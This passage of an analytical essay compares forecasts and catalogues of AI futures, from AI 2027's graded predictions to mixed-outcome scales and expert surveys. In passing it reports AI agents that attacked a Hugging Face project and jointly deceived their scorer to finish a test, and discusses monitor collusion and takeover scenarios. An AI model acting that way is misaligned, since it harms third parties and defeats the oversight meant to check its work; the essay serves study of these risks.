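Variations are a particular problem when they share an assumption. Suppose a catalogue has 20 scenarios with a probability of 5% each. If they were independent, the chance of at least one happening would be 64%. But if every scenario requires one AI to pull far ahead of all its rivals, and the chance of that is 10%, the chance of at least one happening can't exceed 10%. This limit applies even if the scenarios differ in other ways, such as whether they involve nanotechnology, blackmail or engineered viruses.

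Ordinary risk analysis can correct for such biases with base rates, or how often similar things have happened before. For example, an engineer can test thousands of valves and count how many fail. But nobody has built a superintelligence, and it is unclear what counts as similar. Earlier technologies have never wiped out humanity, which suggests a low risk of extinction, but many large animals died out after humans reached their continents, which suggests a higher one. Both comparisons have some merit, and the historical record doesn't settle how much weight each should get.

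The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence that the risk is low. Even with a 26% risk each year, there would be a 5% chance of ten years without a catastrophe. The systems are also changing quickly, so the risk from last year's models may be a poor guide to the risk from next year's. Extinction would leave no one to record it, so any record people can examine will show that it hasn't happened, however high the risk was.

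### Reviews, tests and scores

Outside reviewers can find errors that authors miss. Forecasters at the company FutureSearch studied the models behind *AI 2027* and expected superhuman coders to take longer to arrive, because of research bottlenecks, commercial incentives and government intervention. Three of the scenario's authors moved towards this view during 2025, but two moved back in early 2026.

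Review is less effective at catching problems in a story's premises. According to *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, the cryptocurrency developer Vitalik Buterin argued that individuals need AIs that run on their own computers and are loyal to them. Kokotajlo replied that in the race ending, humanity never learns how to make AIs loyal. This is a fair description of the story, but whether people would fail to learn this is one of the main points in dispute.

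Researchers can also test single steps, as Järviniemi and colleagues did when they replayed the AISI incident. In the six-step story, proving that one step is certain raises the overall probability only from 26% to 33%, while showing that one step has just a 10% chance lowers it to 3%. A chain is therefore easier to undermine than to confirm, provided it is the only route to the outcome. Touzet and colleagues add that capability tests measure a source of risk, and that estimating the harm also requires an account of who would use the capability, against what and how.

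A third check is to compare dated predictions with what happened. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project did this for the numbers in its own scenario and concluded that progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted. The group had expected the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, to rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's annual revenue, at about $20 billion, slightly exceeded the predicted $18 billion. The leading company was at most two months ahead of its rivals, compared with three to nine months in the scenario.

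The group got 65% by averaging within categories first, because seven of the 15 predictions concerned computing power. A plain average of the individual predictions gives 75%. The group also found an error in a graph published with the scenario. AI's ability to complete long coding tasks was improving at 66% of the pace shown in that graph, but it was on schedule according to the curve they had meant to publish. They admit that some of their descriptions of AI were already true when they published them.

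Forecasters with no stake in the scenario made similar mistakes. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey of forecasts for that year. According to the AI Futures Project, respondents overestimated the SWE-bench Verified score at the end of 2025, expecting 88% when the actual figure was 81%, and underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by a factor of about two.

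The authors' later forecasts have moved in both directions. By the end of 2025, they expected slower progress than they had in April. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again. They also acknowledged a large weakness in their main method, since nobody knows how long a task an AI must be able to complete to count as an automated coder.

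The largest change came in November, after the evaluation group METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI accounted for a 1.7-fold speed-up, which put this measure five months ahead of *AI 2027*. They now expect an AI that outperforms the best human researchers to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had put the probability of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They took the surprise as a sign that the model was wrong and began looking for the mistake.

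These scores are good evidence about the pace of AI development, and they make the group more accountable than most catalogue writers. They are much weaker evidence about the scenarios' endings, because someone could predict revenue and coding ability perfectly and still be wrong about whether AIs would turn against their developers. That part of the story has no intermediate numbers to score.

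## Mixed outcomes and how they compare with the catalogues

Many possible outcomes fall between the two endings of *AI 2027*. In a mixed outcome, people keep some of what they value and lose the rest, or keep control over only part of their lives. For instance, they might be healthy and free to choose their friends, work and religion, while AI systems that nobody can vote out run their governments.

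Almost any outcome could still follow a mixed decade in which AI cures several diseases and puts millions of people out of work.

### Lists of survivable futures

In 2011, the computer engineer Wei Dai outlined the futures that seemed "not completely disastrous" and seemed to have more than a negligible chance of happening. Dai imagined picking out the futures in which humanity or its values had survived in some form, then working backwards to see how. The outline sorts them mainly by which came first: copying human minds into computers, making people more intelligent, or writing an AI from scratch.

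If AI came first, people might have survived because somebody planned it well or because they were lucky. Dai lists four possible sources of luck. There might be an objective morality that a capable AI would discover. AI values might evolve towards something people can live with. AIs might spare people because of acausal trade, as Matolcsi later proposed. Competing AIs might also respect human property because it suits them, which is close to Thompson's model. One commenter found the first two very hard to believe. Dai's outline doesn't indicate how well the survivors would live.

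*Five Worlds of AI* (Aaronson and Barak, 2023) pays more attention to what life would be like.

| World | How far AI goes | What happens to people |
|---|---|---|
| AI-Fizzle | It soon runs out of steam | Limited effects, good or bad |
| Futurama | It matches the industrial revolution but remains a tool | Large benefits overall, with some harm |
| AI-Dystopia | As in Futurama | Surveillance, job losses and entrenched inequality |
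| Singularia | It improves itself and acts like a new species | Abundance under benevolent AIs |
| Paperclipalypse | As in Singularia | Extinction |

Aaronson and Barak deliberately chose extreme cases and accept that the real future may be a mixture. They add that people might disagree about whether a given future is Futurama or AI-Dystopia, much as they now disagree about modern civilisation. A reader thought the list lacked a world that changes quickly and dramatically in ways so mixed that its overall value is a matter of opinion. This omission is greatest for the most powerful AI, where the list includes only paradise and extinction.

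Yudkowsky objected in the comments that the paperclip story doesn't depend on an AI having a single strange goal. An AI might have thousands of small desires, and if 90% of them were easy to satisfy but the other 10% called for using up all the nearby galaxies, people would still die. Barak replied that a thousand such goals are much the same as one. He argued that most humans would recoil from any goal that used up even the Earth, and that an AI unable to predict the distant future would have reason to preserve people in case they proved useful.

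Barak's last point gives an AI a reason to keep something of humanity, though perhaps only a small population or a good set of records. Yudkowsky is right that a mixture of goals need not produce a mixed outcome. The outcome depends on whether any of the goals gives enough weight to people.

### A seven-step scale

In 2022, Soares and his colleague Rob Bensinger sorted futures by how good the whole reachable universe would be. The right-hand column shows Soares's rough odds as percentages for one unlikely case, in which people never build superintelligence and no aliens interfere.

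| Step | Meaning | Chance without superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Strong utopia | At least 95% of the possible value | 14% |
| Weak utopia | Less, but as good as filling the universe with glorious human civilisations | 68% |
| Pretty good | As good as filling it with lives like that of a fairly happy person in 2022 | 3% |
| Conscious meh | Worse than that but no worse than an empty universe, with a lot of conscious experience | 7% |
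| Unconscious meh | The same range of value, with little or no conscious experience | 7% |
| Weak dystopia | Worse than an empty universe | 1% |
| Strong dystopia | About as bad as physically possible | Under 0.5% |

Soares spreads the probability fairly widely here, except for misaligned AI. He expects the default outcome to be "a wasteland of molecular squiggles", which belongs under "unconscious meh". He gives strong dystopia less than 0.5% in this case too. He is also about 90% confident that fewer than 1% of several hundred unrelated superintelligences would be conscious. His remaining doubt is mostly about whether his view of consciousness is right.

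On that view, human consciousness is largely an accident of evolution, and a system can steer the world without it. Soares imagines a time machine that tries a random series of actions and resets time unless the result is a universe full of paperclips. It would eventually produce well-defended paperclip factories without thinking or feeling anything. Soares also expects ordinary AI training to produce systems whose values are less like ours than those of evolved minds would be, because training rewards performance on chosen tasks, not survival over many generations.

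The time machine thought experiment shows that achieving a goal doesn't logically require consciousness. The thought experiment is weaker evidence about AI, because nobody can build such a machine and a real AI would have to plan, learn and keep track of itself. The dispute is over whether doing those things produces consciousness. An unconscious AI might also run conscious simulations, as in Bostrom's concept of mind crime.

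The scale also fails to distinguish some mixed outcomes that people would care about a great deal. Suppose an AI leaves the Earth alone and turns everything else into squiggles. Eight billion people might live well, but the reachable universe would contain hardly any consciousness, so this could still count as "unconscious meh". Greenblatt's estimates of how many people would die in a takeover would barely affect the classification.

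### Surviving with little of the possible value

Soares is about as confident of the opposite result if people solve alignment. *Solving alignment isn't enough for a flourishing future* cites him as giving utopia a 100% chance in that case, and objects that AIs that do the tasks people want would leave many problems unsolved. People could still neglect wild animals, mistreat digital minds or fight catastrophic wars. The disagreement is smaller than it looks, because Soares assumes people have learned to aim a superintelligence at what they would ideally want, which is much harder than getting it to do its tasks.

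*Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) makes the most detailed case that humanity could survive and still lose most of what it might have had. Suppose humanity has an 80% chance of avoiding catastrophe this century, and a surviving civilisation achieves on average 10% of the value of the best feasible future. MacAskill's own views are close to these figures. Guaranteeing survival would add 0.2 × 0.1, or 2% of the best future's value. Making every surviving future as good as possible would add 0.8 × 0.9, or 72%, which is 36 times as much. He admits that it is much less clear how to do this.

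The philosopher Fin Moorhouse, who wrote part of the series with MacAskill, helped compile a list of mistakes that a rich and peaceful civilisation might make without noticing. It might own digital minds, or give them the vote and so lose whatever is distinctive about human values. It might fill space with blissful machines when friendship and knowledge also matter, or devote vast resources to friendship and knowledge when only bliss matters. In many of these cases no option is safe, because an option that is right on one moral view is catastrophic on another.

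One mistake could be enough to lose most of the value if value is a product of factors. Suppose a future scores 80% on each of ten factors, such as happiness, freedom, diversity and the treatment of digital minds. The average is 80%, but the product is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%.

Nothing has gone badly wrong in this future. Another future might score 100% on nine factors and 10% on the tenth, which would give an average of 91% and a product of 10%.

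MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example with five factors, each scored randomly between 0 and 1. A future that beats 75% of the others has a value of only 0.034, which is about 7% of the value of a future that beats 99.9% of them (about 0.48).

MacAskill and Moorhouse define value through gambles, so the 11% means that a future scoring 80% on everything is exactly as good as an 11% chance of the best future and an 89% chance of extinction. Anyone who accepts the figure must think that a 12% chance of the best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than the certainty of scoring 80% on everything. Many people would find that absurd. They could instead take the tenth root of the product, which values this future at 80%. Both methods rank all futures in the same order, so the ranking alone doesn't determine how much better one future is than another.

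The main objection is that many people's values are less demanding. Someone might be satisfied with what MacAskill and Moorhouse call a common-sense utopia, in which a hundred billion happy people live more or less as they like, nature recovers and animals suffer very little. They reply that a consistent "easygoing" view is surprisingly hard to construct. If value keeps rising in proportion to resources, a civilisation that stays in one solar system misses nearly all the value it could have achieved, since a galaxy could hold billions of times as much. Capping the value of the whole universe hardly helps, because the universe is so big that the value of humanity's share would still be almost proportional to the size of that share.

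A limit on the value that humanity itself can add would help more, and it seems closer to how most people think. They may want everyone to have a good life without wanting a billion times as many people to have one. MacAskill and Moorhouse don't claim to have ruled out every easygoing view. They extend the idea that value is fragile from an AI's goals to humanity's own, and their argument is at least as much about ethics as about what will happen.

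### Expecting ordinary change

Other writers doubt that AI will transform the world so completely. *The Three Main Doctrines on the Future of AI*, by Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, places them in a "replacement" camp, which expects AI to take over many human tasks without ending the economy, the system of separate states or the human species. The paper's other two camps of expert opinion are "dominance", which expects whoever first builds superintelligence to gain power over everyone else, and "extinction", which expects humanity to lose control of it. Two of the paper's authors work for ControlAI, which campaigns against superintelligence, so this description of the replacement camp comes from its opponents.

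The best-known example from this last group is probably Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. The group's members disagree about how much work AI will do and whether the effects will be good. Most of the futures they expect are mixed.

By late 2026, part of the replacement view, as Amadori and colleagues describe it, has turned out to be wrong. People who hold this view expect AI mainly to do existing jobs faster and more cheaply, and not to make scientific breakthroughs of its own. But this year an OpenAI model disproved an 80-year-old conjecture about distances between points in a plane, and Claude did much of the work on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. They also expect fairly slow progress, but METR estimates that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed.

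The predictions about society have held up so far. States are still sovereign, and people still work, own things and buy them. But this would also be true shortly before a sudden takeover, so it is weak evidence against one. Even with extraordinary AI, change could still be ordinary if companies, courts and governments take decades to reorganise around it. New mathematical results are little evidence of how fast these institutions will move.

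### Barak's hot mess

Barak, who works at Harvard and OpenAI, returned to the subject in July 2026 with *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* He thinks AI will probably turn out well, but describes five overlapping families of scenarios in which it doesn't:

- People use AI to cause a catastrophe, for example with a biological weapon.
- AI systems escape control and disempower people or harm them on a large scale.
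- A few people gain control of a democracy, through extreme wealth or by using AI to make it authoritarian.
- Authoritarian countries gain power over democratic ones.
- Many smaller problems combine into a "hot mess".

Barak thinks the "hot mess" is the most likely outcome if things go badly. (Hägele and colleagues use the same phrase to mean the inconsistent errors of a single model.) In his example, job losses turn the public against AI, which slows the construction of data centres. Companies then save their scarce computing power for their richest customers. After a terrorist attack that uses AI, the US government restricts new models to laboratories and national security. China starts a secret programme, and eventually one side thinks it has a temporary advantage and strikes first.

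Each step is familiar from ordinary politics, which makes the story more believable than most takeover stories. But the hot mess is a catch-all category, which Barak describes as both "none of the above" and "all of the above". It is likely partly because it is so broad that almost any bad future could count as an example afterwards.

The list is more useful for showing how remedies conflict. Restricting access to powerful models may prevent some misuse, but it concentrates power in whoever keeps access. Spreading AI widely disperses power but may allow more misuse. Barak would therefore keep restrictions narrow and aim them at measurable risks.

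He is less worried about takeover because he thinks present models show only "bounded misalignment", meaning they misunderstand a task or pursue it too eagerly but don't pretend to work on it while secretly pursuing an unrelated goal. If he is right, a model acting as a monitor has no reason to conspire with the model it is watching, and adding monitors makes failures easier to catch.

The incidents of that July fit this description because the agents were pursuing their assigned tasks, but the incidents don't entirely support the conclusion. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together to deceive their scorer. A monitor with different instructions might have reported them, though it would be less reliable if it picked up its standards from the behaviour around it, as Vaid's agents did.

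Barak also doubts that AI can stay slightly misaligned once AIs help to build their successors. Misalignment would roughly double in seven generations if each were 10% more misaligned than the last, and roughly halve if each were 10% less misaligned. Keeping it level would require a very exact balance. This is a reason to think that some mixed worlds are temporary, although people could also stop building new generations.

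### Asking which premise fails

Doom scenarios usually ask how people could die. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, ask how they could live. They begin with an argument that has two premises: AI will become extremely powerful, and if it does, it will destroy humanity. If humanity survives, at least one premise must be false, which could happen in four ways:

1. Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming powerful enough.
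2. Humanity bans the research.
3. Powerful AIs have goals that keep them from destroying humanity.
4. People reliably detect and disable any AI that would destroy it.

Each story has its own difficulty. AI attracts so much money and talent that barriers to progress would have to be very hard to overcome. A ban would require every country to give up something valuable. AIs may compete with people for resources or resent their control. Oversight has to become more reliable as systems become more powerful.

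Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. If each has a 50% chance of working once the earlier ones have failed, the chance of destruction is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. It is 0.01% for an optimist who gives each story a 90% chance, and 66% for a pessimist who gives each 10%. The pessimist's chance of destruction is therefore 6,561 times the optimist's. Cappelen and colleagues present this as the ratio between their chances of survival, but those are 34% and 99.99%, which differ by a factor of about three.

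They conclude that a risk below 5% is hard to justify. To get the risk down to 5%, someone who gives the first two stories a combined 80% chance would still need at least 75% confidence that good goals or oversight will work if both of those stories fail. They acknowledge that the result depends on the list being complete. A fifth story with an even chance of working would cut the risk from 6% to 3%.

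As with Barak's families, a measure that helps in one scenario can hurt in another. For example, a safety device that prevents an alarming accident might also prevent the public outcry that would have led to a ban. This doesn't make accidents desirable, because they would certainly cause harm and might not lead to a ban.

The four stories classify most mixed outcomes as either destruction or survival. Near-extinction counts as destruction, and so does a world in which people can no longer make meaningful choices. A world in which AIs hold political power but leave people free in their private lives counts as survival.

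### One world, several verdicts

That last world is a good test of how much these analyses differ.

- For Cappelen and colleagues, it is survival.
- For Sienicki and Sienicki, it is permanent disempowerment if people cannot regain influence.
- For Soares and Bensinger, its value depends mostly on what the AIs do with the rest of the universe.
- For MacAskill, who counts misaligned takeover among the futures worth roughly nothing, it may be a near-total loss.
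- For Barak, a future under the control of AI is not a good one, even if people are well off.

They could all agree about every event in this world and still disagree about how bad it is. Other disagreements come from different assumptions about the AI.

| Analysis | Number of AIs | Whether people can correct the AI | Speed | Whether value comes in degrees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paperclip maximiser | One | No | Sudden | No |
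| Soares and Bensinger | Any number | Not once it is a misaligned superintelligence | Not specified | Yes, in seven steps |
| MacAskill | Many | Yes, until somebody makes present values permanent | Possibly years or decades | Yes, continuously |
| Replacement view | Many | Yes | Gradual | Yes |
| Barak | Many | Yes, while misalignment stays bounded | About a decade | Yes, informally |
| Cappelen and colleagues | Any number | Only if oversight works | Up to a few thousand years | No |

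Whether people can still correct mistakes probably matters most. If a paperclip maximiser's owners can change its goal, it is a fault they can fix. Slow progress and rival AIs make people safer mainly by giving them more time and more allies for correcting mistakes. Neither guarantees safety, since gradual disempowerment is slow and involves many AIs. Judging outcomes by degrees of value doesn't change what happens, but it does affect which risks seem worth taking. Someone who sees only survival and doom may accept a permanent dictatorship to avoid a small risk of extinction.

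### What experts expect

Surveys give very different probabilities, partly because their questions cover different events. The table combines results from *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026).

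| Respondents | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Audience at a Harvard event on the subject | Almost the same | Median about 50% |
| 241 language models, 2026 | The same | 10% |
| 272 experts, 2025 | More than a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or something similar by 2030 | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
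| Expert panel, 2026 | A major harmful event driven by AI by 2050 | More likely than not |

The Harvard audience chose to attend, so its answers are a poor guide to general opinion. The language models learned from human writing, including writing about these surveys, so their agreement adds little independent evidence.

The survey question put to the 1,321 researchers combines extinction with disempowerment, so the answers don't show how likely researchers think mixed outcomes are. Someone who answered 5% might mean 4% for extinction and 1% for a comfortable life without power, or the reverse. A loss of $100 billion differs from both outcomes because the world could recover from it within a few years.

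Individual estimates are even harder to compare. Amadori and colleagues list figures from 0% for the AI researcher Yann LeCun to more than 95% for Yudkowsky. Klainerman's *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) cites Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, who puts the risk of extinction at about 50% but gives no date. It also cites Marcus Williams of OpenAI, who reportedly gives 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026) reports a figure of more than 10%. Christiano has become more worried about the near future. Chivers's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reports that he now sees a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon.

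In November, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported that more than half of respondents to the newest survey of AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. A researcher who puts the risk of extinction at 5% could easily hold this policy view, and so could one who worries mainly about jobs.

### Why they disagree

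In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) looked for the source of such disagreements in 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast. They used several language models to break each guest's argument into premises and then compared optimists with pessimists. On existential risk, 40% of the basic disagreements concerned what causes what, 26% concerned what will happen, and 11% concerned values. Only 19% were about present facts, although facts made up 39% of the premises.

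LeCun and Yampolskiy both regard human extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to improve gradually and thinks good AIs can contain bad ones, while Yampolskiy expects systems that rewrite themselves and argues that nobody gets a second chance after an existential failure. They disagree largely about how fast AI will improve and whether failures can be corrected, the same issues that arise in the comparison of the catalogues.

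The guests on one podcast don't represent all experts, and language models may misread what people leave unsaid. The low share of disagreement attributed to values may also be due to the topic, because hardly anyone defends extinction. In the same study, disagreements about AI companions depended much more on values, such as whether comfort from a machine counts as real companionship. Disputes about mixed outcomes would probably also depend more on values, because people can agree that an AI will keep everyone safe and entertained and still disagree about whether it has done them any good.

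### What "realistic" can mean

Mixed outcomes often seem more realistic than paradise or extinction because past technologies have had mixed effects. This is a reasonable starting point, but it assumes that AI resembles past technologies, which people who predict extinction deny. Predicting a mixed future is also vaguer than predicting a paperclip maximiser, because a mixed future could be anything from a slightly worse welfare state to an AI keeping humans in a zoo. The vaguer prediction should therefore be more probable, but it is less useful for deciding what to prepare for.

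Another possible meaning is that a scenario matches expert expectations, but experts have a poor record of predicting how fast AI will advance. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. The Riemann hypothesis is one of these seven famous mathematical problems, each of which carries a million-dollar prize, and the proof came a year after the forecast. The forecast wasn't exactly wrong, since it rated the event more likely than not, but few of those experts can have expected it in the first of the 15 years.

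Groups also disagree about the near future. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) asked when AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The median answer was 2030 for experts, 2028 for forecasters with excellent records and 2037 for the public. A scenario in which AI reaches this level in 2032 could therefore seem late to the experts and forecasters but early to the public.

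A scenario could also be realistic in the sense that each step relies on something people have already observed. Barak's hot mess scenario does well by this standard, and one in which an AI dismantles the Earth does badly. But this standard favours scenarios that resemble past events. In 2024, it would have counted against a scenario in which an AI attacks a stranger's software project to finish a test, yet that had happened by the summer of 2026.

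Perhaps the most useful test of a scenario is whether evidence could disprove it before the predicted outcome arrives. Barak expects careful monitoring to reveal scheming if it develops, so catching a model hiding a long-term goal would count heavily against bounded misalignment. The replacement view would be hard to defend if AI companies began to supply their own energy, chips and customers without human help. MacAskill's claim that survivors will waste most of the future's value is much harder to test, because the people in such a future might be content.
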